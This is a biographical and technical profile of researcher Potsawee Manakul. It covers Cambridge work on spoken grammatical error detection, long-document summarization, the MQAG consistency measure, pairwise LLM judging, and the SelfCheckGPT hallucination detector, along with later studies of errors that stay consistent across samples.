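# Potsawee Manakul: from speech and language research at Cambridge to checking the reliability of language models

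## Education, positions and collaborators

Potsawee Manakul is a researcher in speech and language processing, best known for SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method for finding hallucinations in text written by a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write answers. Hallucinations are statements that read well but are false or have no support. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same prompt several times and treats facts that change between answers as suspect. The answers can differ because they are produced by sampling, in which the model draws each next piece of text by chance, according to its probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one.

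The method came out of research on summaries. In a 2024 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Improving Abstractive Summarization and Information Consistency Assessment*, Manakul studied how to produce summaries automatically and check them against their sources, then applied the checking methods to LLMs more widely. Manakul's later work, at the company SCB 10X in Bangkok and more recently at Stanford, is on Thai-language models and models that handle speech.

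### Engineering at Cambridge, 2015 to 2019

Most of the dates of study and employment come from a CV that Manakul updated in February 2025. Manakul won a silver medal at the International Physics Olympiad in 2014, received a Thai Government Scholarship in 2015, and began a B.A. in information and computer engineering at Cambridge that October. Manakul finished the B.A. in June 2018 and then took an M.Eng. in the same subject, completing it in June 2019 with first-class honours and distinction.

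Manakul spent two undergraduate summers as a software intern, at Healthera and MediaTek. In the summer of 2018, Manakul did a research internship at the university on programs that detect grammatical errors, which also became the subject of the M.Eng. year. In the M.Eng. dissertation, *Automatic Assessment of English as a Second Language*, Manakul (2019) thanks the supervisor, Mark Gales, "for inspiring my interest in the area of spoken language processing".

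Gales works in Cambridge's engineering department on speech recognition and its uses. In 2019 the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) listed lecture topics for Gales that included speech recognition for languages with little training data and the assessment of spoken English. The second topic falls within the work of the Institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment (ALTA). According to Cambridge Language Sciences' *New Institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment (ALTA)*, the institute has researchers from computing, engineering and linguistics, and the exam board Cambridge English Language Assessment agreed to fund it for five years from October 2013. ALTA's stated main objective is AI technology that improves the teaching, learning and assessment of English.

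In *Applying Deep Learning in Non-native Spoken English Assessment*, Kate Knill (2019), a senior researcher at Cambridge, described the aim of the speech work as assessing people who talk freely, without simplifying the test to suit the machine. *Towards Learning Orientated Assessment for Non-native Learner Spoken English*, a March 2019 talk by Knill, Gales and colleagues, names Manakul, then an M.Eng. student, as a member of the team.

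### The first papers: grammatical errors in speech

Spontaneous speech is difficult for a grammar checker. In Manakul's example, two people arrange a game of tennis, and the raw transcript runs their words together without punctuation and includes every "um". A program has to work out who is speaking, find where each sentence ends and remove the hesitations before it can detect that "in evening" lacks an article and that "have to finishing" should be "have to finish".

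In *Automatic Grammatical Error Detection of Non-native Spoken Learner English*, Knill, Gales and colleagues (2019) examined how well a detector built for writing could cope with this. Manakul was the third of four authors. The detector was a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions and estimates the probability that each word is wrong in its context. In the paper's example, "Internet was something amazing for me", it gives "Internet" a 98% probability of being wrong and every other word 5% or less.

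The training text was 14.1 million words of written exam answers. The team removed spelling mistakes, punctuation and capital letters to make it more like a transcript. They had far less annotated speech. The main spoken test set held about 72,000 words from 226 candidates who took BULATS, a business English exam. Their first languages were Arabic, Dutch, French, Polish, Thai and Vietnamese.

The team scored the detector by precision (P, the share of its warnings that are right) and recall (R, the share of real errors it catches), and combined the two so that precision weighs more:

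F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

F0.5 penalises false alarms more than missed errors, because a learner who is told about an error they didn't make is worse off than one who is told nothing. The detector scored 57.6 out of 100 on written exams and 44.1 on human transcripts of the BULATS speech. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set from the target domain, raised the speech score to 55.8. No model was tested on speakers whose answers had been used to tune it. Knill and colleagues acknowledged that part of the gain might come from the model learning the habits of the one annotator who had marked the data. They also checked a small sample of the detector's apparent false alarms and judged that about 40% could be real errors the annotator had missed, such as "I think you need taxi".

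A working product has no human transcriber, though. With transcripts from a speech recognizer, the score fell to 26.6, and fine-tuning raised it only to 37.3. The recognizer got about a quarter of all words wrong, but two crowd-sourced human transcribers also differed on about 25%. The system did worst with beginners, who made the most grammatical errors and so had the most to gain from feedback. The recognizer's error rate was 39% for them, against 21% for the most advanced speakers.

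A second paper, presented at the Interspeech conference in September 2019, took up the recognizer's part in this. Lu, Gales and colleagues, in *Impact of ASR Performance on Spoken Grammatical Error Detection*, with Manakul as fourth of six authors, ran the same kind of detector on the output of three recognizers of increasing accuracy. They also tried a filter. A recognizer attaches a confidence score to each word, and the filtered system gives feedback only if two conditions hold: the confidence exceeds one threshold, and the detector's probability of a grammatical error exceeds another. A warning on a misheard word counted as a false alarm. Before any fine-tuning on speech, the results were these:

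| Recognizer | Words wrong | F0.5 | F0.5 with confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.5% | 25.7 | 27.2 |
| Second | 21.3% | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| Third | 19.5% | 29.4 | 31.2 |

The best confidence threshold was about 0.4. Above that, the filter threw out too many words that the recognizer had heard correctly, and the system missed real errors. Fine-tuning on recognizer output helped much more than the filter, raising the best system's score from 29.4 to 39.9. The filter then added only 0.7. Human transcripts still gave 55.8 after fine-tuning.

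Even these figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because in both studies the researchers used human annotation to remove false starts and repetitions and to cut the BULATS answers into sentence-like units. In a third 2019 paper, *Disfluency Detection for Spoken Learner English*, Lu, Gales and colleagues, including Manakul, tried to automate the first of these steps by detecting disfluent stretches, so that transcripts would be closer to written text, for which far more labelled data exists.

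Manakul's dissertation covers error detection and then correction. One approach to correction used a language model to choose the most natural of several candidate wordings, and needed no annotated examples. It scored an F0.5 of 18.4 on BULATS. The other treated correction as translation from faulty English into good English. Trained on written sentences paired with their corrections, that system scored 33.9, and fine-tuning on speech data added 7.2. As in the detection papers, a modest amount of data from the right domain improved results substantially.

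The 2019 filter and SelfCheckGPT both deal with the practical problem of deciding when to trust machine-generated text, though I would be cautious about seeing the earlier work as a precursor. The filter could use the recognizer's confidence scores, whereas SelfCheckGPT is meant to work where no such scores are available.

### Doctorate, industry posts and Stanford

Manakul began the PhD in October 2019, again under Gales, in the Machine Intelligence Laboratory of the engineering department. Its main subject was abstractive summarization, which means writing a summary in new words instead of copying sentences from the source (extractive summarization). Abstractive summaries can be more concise, but they can also state things that the source does not contain. During these years Manakul also supervised Cambridge undergraduates in information theory and mathematics.

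From September 2021 to March 2022, Manakul was an applied scientist intern at Amazon in Berlin, developing a model for video summarization. Manakul credits the model with a 4% improvement in "automation rate", which the CV does not define, and lists a resulting paper at the Amazon Computer Vision Conference in 2022.

In November 2023, before finishing the doctorate, Manakul joined SCB 10X, part of the Thai group SCBX, as a senior research scientist. Manakul was on the founding team of Typhoon, a family of Thai-language models. The team had started in a programme meant to produce a start-up, and became a new AI research lab for SCBX.

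Manakul's thesis is dated 29 February 2024, while Manakul's CV lists the PhD as running to May 2024. The dates may mark different steps, such as submission and the award of the degree, but neither document explains the difference. In *About Me*, an older homepage text, Manakul still writes as a PhD student who also works on Typhoon. That description fits late 2023 and early 2024, when the PhD and the Typhoon work overlapped, but is now out of date.

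Manakul's Stanford post is less well documented. The latest available CV, from February 2025, has no Stanford entry. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language and Instruction Following Capabilities of Audio Language Models* (Manakul, Sun and colleagues), an Interspeech paper from later that year, lists SCB 10X as Manakul's only affiliation. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues), from February 2026, lists both Stanford University and SCB 10X and gives a Stanford email address for Manakul. Neither that paper nor its SODA project page gives a job title.

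### Collaborators

Gales is Manakul's most frequent co-author. Manakul's page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics, lists nine joint papers up to 2025. The archive does not include their Interspeech papers, so the real number is higher.

Adian Liusie co-wrote five of those nine papers with Manakul, including SelfCheckGPT. The other four cover checking summaries with multiple-choice questions, summarizing medical notes, correcting the bias that particular words introduce when a prompt turns a language model into a classifier, and, in a 2024 paper, having LLMs compare pairs of texts instead of scoring each text alone. Liusie was first author of the last two.

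Guangzhi Sun, of the Cambridge engineering department, has worked with Manakul on both text and audio. One of their 2025 papers combines the judgments of several LLM judges without being given the right answers. Another, also with Gales, concerns "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Sun, Manakul and their co-authors argued that many existing techniques only obscure the knowledge with incorrect or irrelevant information, and that suitable questions can still get the model to reveal it. Their alternative generates multiple-choice questions about the person to be forgotten and trains the model until it assigns each option about the same probability. The resulting model refused over 90% of the time, and its uncertainty on probing questions was close to that of random choice.

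Manakul's main link to the Typhoon work is Kunat Pipatanakul, a colleague at SCB 10X and first author of the first Typhoon paper in 2023. The two have also studied reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. With Pittawat Taveekitworachai and Sarana Nutanong, they tested five kinds of instructions placed before each training question, including instructions to reason, plan or recall knowledge first. Each of the five trained models did better than its counterpart that received such instructions only at the time of use. The collaboration continued into 2026 with *Extending Audio Context for Long-Form Understanding in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chaichana, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on longer recordings.

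At SCB 10X, Manakul also started a research collaboration with VISTEC, a Thai institute of science and technology. Nutanong co-authored six of his papers from 2024 and 2025, most of them with the same group of Thai researchers, including Peerat Limkonchotiwat, Can Udomcharoenchaikit and Ekapol Chuangsuwanich. Several deal with reasoning or search across languages. In one, the researchers trained smaller models on a larger model's worked solutions, including wrong ones, and the smaller models became more accurate on high-school exam questions in languages they had not seen in training.

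Two others concern shortcut learning, where a model picks up a superficial cue that happens to go with the right answer. Safety filters for LLMs relied heavily on particular keywords and performed worse when the distribution of those keywords changed. Reducing this reliance was not enough to fix the problem, and the researchers concluded that training must also encourage the use of the features that matter.

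Diyi Yang, the senior collaborator at Stanford, is an assistant professor of computer science. Yang's research combines language processing with computational social science, according to Stanford HAI's *Diyi Yang*. Yang's group, the SALT Lab, studies how people and language models work together, partly through large evaluations with human participants. Yang, Manakul and Pipatanakul co-wrote a 2025 paper of this kind, which compared users' preferences among voice models with the models' benchmark scores. The Stanford and Bangkok collaborations therefore overlapped before Manakul listed both institutions on the 2026 paper.

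## Summarizing long documents and judging the result

When Manakul began a doctorate, the best summarization models could not process a whole podcast episode. Transcripts in the Spotify collection that Manakul worked on average 5,727 words. BART, the pre-trained model behind most of this research, accepts only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which covers about the first six minutes of speech.

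Raising BART's limit on input length takes much more computation because BART is a transformer, and its self-attention step compares every token of the input with every other token to work out which ones are relevant to each other. An input of N tokens needs N × N comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

### Two remedies for long inputs

Manakul and Gales (2021), in *Long-Span Summarization via Local Attention and Content Selection*, tried two ways around this. The first, local attention, compares each token only with its neighbours within a fixed-width window. For 4,096 tokens, full attention takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million comparisons. A window of 1,024 tokens cuts that to 4,096 × 1,024, or about 4.2 million. Each local comparison took about 1.72 times as much memory as one in full attention, so the attention step still needed about 43% of the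 original memory rather than 25%.

The attention window can't be too narrow either. Manakul and Gales found that BART's attention reaches an average of 250 to 350 tokens in each direction, which implies a window of more than 700. In their tests, a model with an 8,192-token input and a 512-token window did slightly worse than one with a 4,096-token input and a 1,024-token window.

The second remedy, content selection, drops the less useful sentences before the text reaches the summarizer. During training, a program can pick the sentences that share word pairs with the reference summary. Only about 21% of podcast sentences did, and a model trained on those alone did not learn to condense ordinary text. Filling the remaining space with random sentences worked best. For new documents, which have no reference, a smaller network ranks the sentences. Manakul and Gales trained it both to write summaries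 and to mark the sentences that overlap with the reference, then added the two rankings together.

They scored the results with ROUGE, the standard measure in the field, which compares a summary with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The ROUGE-1 scores, out of 100, were these:

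| Documents | Average words | BART alone | With selection | With local attention | With both | Best earlier single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | 5,727 | 26.43 | 27.28 | 27.36 | 27.81 | 27.91 |
| arXiv papers | 8,584 | 44.96 | 47.68 | 46.59 | 48.79 | 46.91 |
| PubMed papers | 3,865 | 45.06 | 46.49 | 47.47 | 48.06 | 46.34 |

Selection helped more on arXiv, where the papers are longest, and local attention helped more on PubMed. The combined system set records on both in 2021. On podcasts, it scored about the same as Manakul and Gales's best single model from 2020, slightly lower on ROUGE-1 and slightly higher on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Their 2020 ensemble, which combined several models, had a higher ROUGE-1 than either, at 28.57.

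### Meetings, podcasts and medical notes

The sentence-ranking network derives from *Abstractive Spoken Document Summarization using Hierarchical Model with Multi-stage Attention Diversity Optimization*, which Manakul, Gales and Wang presented at Interspeech in 2020. They worked with 137 recorded meetings in which four people design a remote control. Their model is hierarchical, with one layer that processes the words of each utterance and a second that processes the sequence of utterances. Such models tend to repeat themselves when trained on so few meetings, so the researchers rewarded the model for attending to the same utterances while it wrote one sentence and to different ones for the next. Together with two auxiliary training tasks, this raised ROUGE-1 from 39.12 to 44.46.

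A speech recognizer that got 20% of words wrong lowered the best system's score by only about one point. Manakul and colleagues scored higher than their strongest rival on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L but about ten points lower on ROUGE-1. Manakul's CV lists the paper as a finalist for best student paper.

Later that year the same network helped win a competition at TREC, a conference built around shared tasks. Eight teams submitted 22 sets of summaries to its new podcast track, according to Jones, Carterette and colleagues (2021) in *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview*. Manakul and Gales (2020), in *CUED_speech at TREC 2020 Podcast Summarisation Track*, used the hierarchical model's attention to filter each transcript and BART to write the summary. They then trained BART further with ROUGE-L as a reward and averaged the word probabilities of three models.

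Assessors from the US standards institute NIST rated summaries of 179 podcast episodes on a scale from 0 (bad) to 3 (excellent). The Cambridge system averaged 1.777. A rival entry, from *Automatic Summarization of Open-Domain Podcast Episodes* (2020), averaged 1.559, about the same as the simplest Cambridge entry. The podcast creators' own descriptions averaged only 1.291, even though the Cambridge system had learned from such descriptions. This suggested to Manakul and Gales that better-chosen training examples could improve the summaries.

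A second paper from 2021, *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems* (Manakul and Gales), aimed to reduce the computation needed to generate a summary. A transformer attends to the whole input each time it produces a word, but Manakul and Gales hypothesized that each word depends on only a few sentences. When they restricted the model at every step to the five sentences it attended to most, its ROUGE-1 score on news articles fell only slightly, from 44.03 to 43.94. With five random sentences, the score was 39.06.

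Finding the best five this way requires computing the full attention first, so it saves no computation. Manakul and Gales therefore trained a small network to predict them, and the score held at 43.72. They presented this as a proof of feasibility, because the extra network needed a lot of computation itself and could cancel out much of the saving.

The last of the competition systems dealt with scarce data rather than long inputs. In the 2023 ProbSum task, systems had to list a patient's problems from a doctor's progress note, with only 765 notes for training. Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues (2023), in *CUED at ProbSum 2023*, fine-tuned many copies of a medical language model and combined them in two steps. They averaged the copies' word probabilities within groups, then chose the group summary that overlapped most with the others, which filters out odd results. The system placed first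 among nine teams with a ROUGE-L of 32.77, compared with about 30 for single models. Manakul and colleagues noted that the test data was small and that overlap scores are a poor way to assess abstractive summaries.

### What word overlap misses

ROUGE can score a false summary above a true one. If the reference is "Profits rose in March", for example, "Profits fell in March" shares three of its four words, while "The firm earned more that month" shares none. Manakul's thesis, *Improving Abstractive Summarization and Information Consistency Assessment*, points out that nobody can write down every acceptable summary of a text, so matching words against one or two references has limited accuracy.

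Podcast summaries are also harder to judge because the reference, the creator's description of the episode, may be bad. In *Podcast Summary Assessment*, Manakul and Gales (2022) turned the TREC ratings into a public dataset for testing automatic measures. It holds 3,580 rated summaries. For each of 179 episodes, it includes the output of 19 systems and the creator's description. The assessors had graded about a quarter of the descriptions "bad".

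Ranking all 19 systems by their average ROUGE-L scores on this data agreed closely with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.905 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none and −1 is a reversed order). The correlation was −0.28 among the seven best systems, and 0.35 for ranking the summaries of a single episode. ROUGE could therefore separate weak systems from strong ones but not rank the strong ones, which may also explain why *Current Challenges and Future Directions in Podcast Information Access* (2021) reports only a weak correlation between ROUGE and expert judgement on podcasts.

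Measures that compare a summary directly with the transcript avoid the bad references, but most of them did worse than measures that use the references. Extractive systems scored high on them because copied sentences overlap heavily with the source, but the human assessors gave those systems low marks. With the extractive systems excluded, a question-answering measure reached a correlation of about 0.5 with the human marks.

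Models trained on the human ratings did about as well as ROUGE, with a correlation of around 0.9. But BERT, which can process at most 512 tokens, matched a model that can process eight times as many. Manakul and Gales suspected that both models scored summaries mostly on how well they read and made little use of the podcast. When they tried models of this kind on creators' descriptions of new episodes, the average correlation fell to 0.011.

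### MQAG: comparing answers instead of words

A consistency measure should therefore respond to what a summary states, regardless of wording. Earlier researchers had answered the same questions from both the summary and the source, then compared the answers. Those answers were stretches of text, so the comparison still depended on wording, and "NYC" would not match "New York City". *MQAG* (Multiple-choice Question Answering and Generation), by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions.

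The procedure has these steps:

1. One model writes a question and its answer from the summary, and another adds three wrong options.
2. An answering model reads the source and gives each of the four options a probability.
3. The same model answers again from the summary alone.
4. A distance D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

With N questions, the score is one minus the average distance:

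MQAG = 1 − (1/N) × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)

Manakul and colleagues compared four distances and settled on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ × Σ |p(option, from source) − p(option, from summary)|

Suppose the answering model gives the options probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) from the summary and (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) from the source. The differences are 0.6, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 1.2. The distance is half that sum, or 0.6. The most probable answer differs between the two texts, and this question contributes only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the average score.

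Questions written from the summary test whether the source supports the summary's claims, while questions written from the source test coverage, or how much of the source the summary retains. Scores from the first kind agreed better with human ratings in 11 of 12 comparisons, which is expected since the raters mostly looked at consistency.

Some generated questions are too poor to answer even from the text they came from. MQAG filters these out by converting the probabilities from the summary into an "effective number of options", which runs from 1 (certainty) to 4 (a blind guess), and rejecting anything above 2. The filter is strict enough that it would reject the question in the example, whose distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) comes to 2.03. Of 50 questions, about 30 to 36 passed.

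MQAG's scores correlated with human judgements more closely than any other method's on four of six sets of judgements. Its correlation was 0.855 on the podcast data, against 0.718 for the best alternative, and 0.945 on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, against 0.838. These two results compare the average scores of whole systems, which is easier than scoring individual summaries. On the other four sets, which tested individual summaries, the correlations were between about 0.3 and 0.5, and older methods did better on two. In a later test on podcasts by the same researchers, MQAG's correlation was 0.779 for ranking systems but only 0.126 for ranking summaries of the same episode.

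MQAG is also slow. It takes about three seconds per question on an older graphics card, so 50 questions take two and a half minutes per summary. The answering model was trained on English exams set in China, which may bias the questions towards that style. The method doesn't measure fluency or whether a statement is true, so a correct fact that is missing from the source still counts against the summary. The paper won an area chair award at the AACL conference in 2023, and the method became one of the variants of SelfCheckGPT.

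### Judging summaries in pairs

By mid-2023, a simpler option was to prompt an LLM to judge the text. This needs no special training and works for any quality that can be described in a prompt. Asking for a score from 1 to 10 worked tolerably with ChatGPT but badly with smaller open models. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) reasoned that people often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to score each one separately, and tested whether the same holds for LLMs.

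The prompt shows the source and two summaries and asks, for example, which is more consistent. The researchers then read off the probabilities the model gives to the replies "Summary A" and "Summary B" and rescale them to add up to one. The summary with more than 0.5 wins, and the share of comparisons each summary wins fixes its rank. On SummEval, the correlations with human rankings, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

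| Judge | Coherence, single marks | Coherence, pairs | Consistency, single marks | Consistency, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5, 3 billion parameters | 14.5 | 51.2 | 19.8 | 47.1 |
| FlanT5, 11 billion | 0.7 | 44.2 | 11.2 | 37.2 |
| Llama2-chat, 7 billion | 8.6 | 27.9 | 9.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama2-chat, 13 billion | 9.9 | 40.9 | 6.9 | 39.9 |

ChatGPT scored 45.1 and 43.2 when it marked texts one at a time, slightly below a far smaller model that compared them in pairs. MQAG, which was built to assess consistency, scored 28.8 on it. Comparing pairs did not always help. The smallest FlanT5 model gained nothing from it, and a more elaborate scoring prompt raised the larger Llama2 model's coherence result to 53.2, compared with 40.9 in pairs. On one task that required checking a text against structured data, some of the smaller models did better when they marked texts one at a time.

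Comparing texts in pairs also introduces positional bias, a tendency to prefer a text because of its position in the prompt. A judge that sees every pair in both orders should choose the first text exactly half the time. On SummEval, the larger Llama2 model chose it in only 18% to 37% of comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 model showed the opposite bias on the structured-data task, choosing the first text more than 85% of the time. A small change to the prompt's wording raised how often the smaller Llama2 model chose the first text from 17% to 56% when judging consistency.

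A judge that always picks the second text gives every summary the same number of wins, even if each pair is shown in both orders, so the wins cannot be used to rank the summaries. Liusie and colleagues corrected this bias by moving the decision threshold. If the first text wins too rarely at 0.5, they lower the threshold until it wins half of all comparisons, which requires no human ratings. The correction helped the most biased judges most. For the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 model, the correlation on one quality of chatbot replies rose from 42.2 to 59.5, while the less biased 3-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

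The remaining drawback is the number of comparisons. Judging every pair of N texts in both orders takes N × (N − 1) comparisons, which is 240 for SummEval's 16 summaries of each article and 9,900 for a hundred texts. Scoring each text separately would take 16 and 100 judgments. Many of the comparisons are redundant, however. When the researchers compared only four summaries with one another, which takes 12 comparisons, the order of any two agreed with the full ranking 91% of the time. Agreement with human raters was 69.7%, compared with 70.9% for the full set.

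All these judges had 13 billion parameters or fewer, small by later standards, and later work by Manakul and colleagues combined several judges instead of relying on one. Their 2025 method, SkillAggregation, learns how much weight to give each LLM judge's verdict instead of weighting them all equally. One of its three test sets was Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, so the approach extends to pairwise judging. SkillAggregation gave the best results on most of the tasks. Manakul has also used models to judge speech, in the AudioJudge project.

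## Detecting invented facts by comparing a model's answers: SelfCheckGPT

A program can check a summary against the document it summarizes. When an LLM answers a question from memory, there is no such document, so in the thesis *Improving Abstractive Summarization and Information Consistency Assessment*, Manakul judges such answers "with respect to actual knowledge". Doing that directly would require a record of the knowledge, and no database covers everything people ask about. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead checks an answer against other answers from the same model.

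SelfCheckGPT assumes that a model's sampled answers are likely to be similar and contain the same facts when the model has knowledge of a subject, and likely to diverge and contradict one another when it is inventing the facts. A test built to check whether a summary is consistent with its source can then be used with each sample in place of the source. The test measures only agreement, which is a guide to truth only as far as the assumption holds.

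In a May 2023 Washington Post article, *ChatGPT 'hallucinates.' Some researchers worry it isn't fixable*, De Vynck (2023) gives an example from an interview with Manakul, who had asked ChatGPT about the tennis player Roger Federer. Some answers gave Federer five Wimbledon titles and others gave eight, which is correct. Anyone who sees both answers can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

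Hugging Face's *Automatic Hallucination detection with SelfCheckGPT NLI* suggests why such answers vary. It cites an experiment with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A model succeeded about half the time with a shift of 13, which is common in training text, but almost never with a shift of two. On unfamiliar material, no next word is much more likely than the others, so random sampling produces different answers. This explains errors that come from ignorance, but not errors a model has learned well.

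### What the checker can see

A checker that has access to the model's probabilities doesn't need extra samples. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer", but after "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many occupations, which suggests that whichever one it writes is a guess. Methods that use these probabilities, called grey-box methods, can measure how improbable the chosen words were or calculate the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible words.

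ChatGPT's interface did not provide these probabilities when Manakul and colleagues wrote the paper. SelfCheckGPT is a black-box method, so it needs only the text that the model returns. It also requires no database and no training on labelled hallucinations.

### Five ways to compare the answers

All five variants start from one main answer and N samples, and score each sentence of the main answer. A higher score means the sentence is more likely to be invented.

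The BERTScore variant uses an existing measure of how similar two texts are in meaning to find the closest match in each sample to the sentence being checked. It averages these similarities and subtracts the result from one. The n-gram variant trains a very simple language model on the samples and the main answer, as a rough substitute for the LLM's hidden probabilities. Its best version counts single words and scores a sentence by its rarest one, so a name or date that appears in none of the samples raises the score.

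The question-answering variant reuses MQAG, the multiple-choice method for summaries. It generates questions about the sentence being checked, answers them using the main response and then each sample, and counts how often the answers differ. It gives less weight to questions that can't be answered from a given text.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. Manakul and colleagues used a fairly small model trained for this task. They dropped the "no bearing" option and rescaled the other two so that their probabilities add up to one. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction:

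S_NLI = (1/N) × Σ P(sample n contradicts the sentence)

Suppose the main answer gives Federer five Wimbledon titles, and three of five samples give eight. The NLI model might return contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The score is their average, 2.9 / 5 = 0.58. If the main answer had correctly given eight, the same samples would produce 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.42. The true statement scores only slightly better, and a user still has to choose the threshold.

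The last variant uses an LLM to check whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, and the score is again the average.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. They chose from the people with the longest articles, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 wrote one main passage and 20 samples for each person.

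Human annotators then labelled the 1,908 sentences of the main passages, judging 516 accurate, 631 slightly inaccurate and 761 seriously inaccurate. Two annotators labelled the same 201 sentences, and the researchers kept the worse label where they disagreed. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.60 with three labels and 0.75 when both kinds of inaccuracy were combined.

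The main measure was AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a sentence falls. A perfect detector scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of sentences in the class it is meant to find. Since 73% of the sentences contained an error, random guessing scores 73 at finding false sentences and 27 at finding true ones.

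In the table, "serious errors" is a harder test that leaves out 32 wholly invented passages and counts only serious inaccuracies as errors. The last column shows the correlation between the passages' average scores and their average human labels, multiplied by 100.

| Method | False sentences | Serious errors | True sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
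| GPT-3's probabilities, average | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Another model's entropy (LLaMA-30B), average | 80.8 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 33.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
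| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) claims in its abstract to achieve considerably higher AUC-PR than grey-box methods. At finding false sentences, only the NLI and prompting variants did so. The other three did worse than simply checking the probability of GPT-3's least likely token. On serious errors, all five variants beat the grey-box methods, but even the prompting variant reached an AUC-PR of only 53.2. Substituting another model's probabilities worked poorly, so users who can't see the original model's probabilities have good reason to sample several answers instead.

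More samples improved the results, but the gains shrank as samples were added. The n-gram variant needed the most samples before it levelled off. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, the NLI and prompting variants improved considerably, which suggests that a trustworthy source is the better choice where one exists.

The experiment showed that the method can flag doubtful sentences and rank passages by accuracy. The Washington Post article, which Data Center Knowledge reprinted, went further and said that the researchers could "eliminate" incorrect answers. Manakul was more cautious, telling the Post that a model blends information from many places into something plausible and has no concept of when to be more or less creative. Manakul thought a real solution would probably need a learning method that nobody had invented yet, and that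 until then only systems built on top of the language model could reduce the problem. Manakul also lists an August 2023 talk on SelfCheckGPT in ML Collective's series *Deep Learning: Classics and Trends*.

### When the model repeats its mistake

If ChatGPT had given Federer five titles every time, SelfCheckGPT would have missed the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, then sampled 15 more answers at random. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error.

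They ran nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these make up a growing share of the remaining errors. This trend is a more serious problem for SelfCheckGPT than any single failure, because the method mainly catches errors that vary between samples. The models all date from 2024, and it is unclear whether the trend holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

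Tan and colleagues did not test SelfCheckGPT itself. As their example of a consistency method they used semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. It sorts sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread. In its simplest form, where p is the share of samples in each group:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

If six of ten samples give Federer eight titles and four give five, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten give the wrong answer, five, the entropy is zero, the same as if all ten were right.

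The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on science questions, the results were these:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
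| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow partly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that showed no variation, and a method that relies on variation can't detect them. Correct answers do sometimes vary, so they can look more suspicious than the errors, which would explain scores below 0.5. They also sampled with less randomness than Manakul and colleagues had used, and some of these errors might have varied at SelfCheckGPT's setting.

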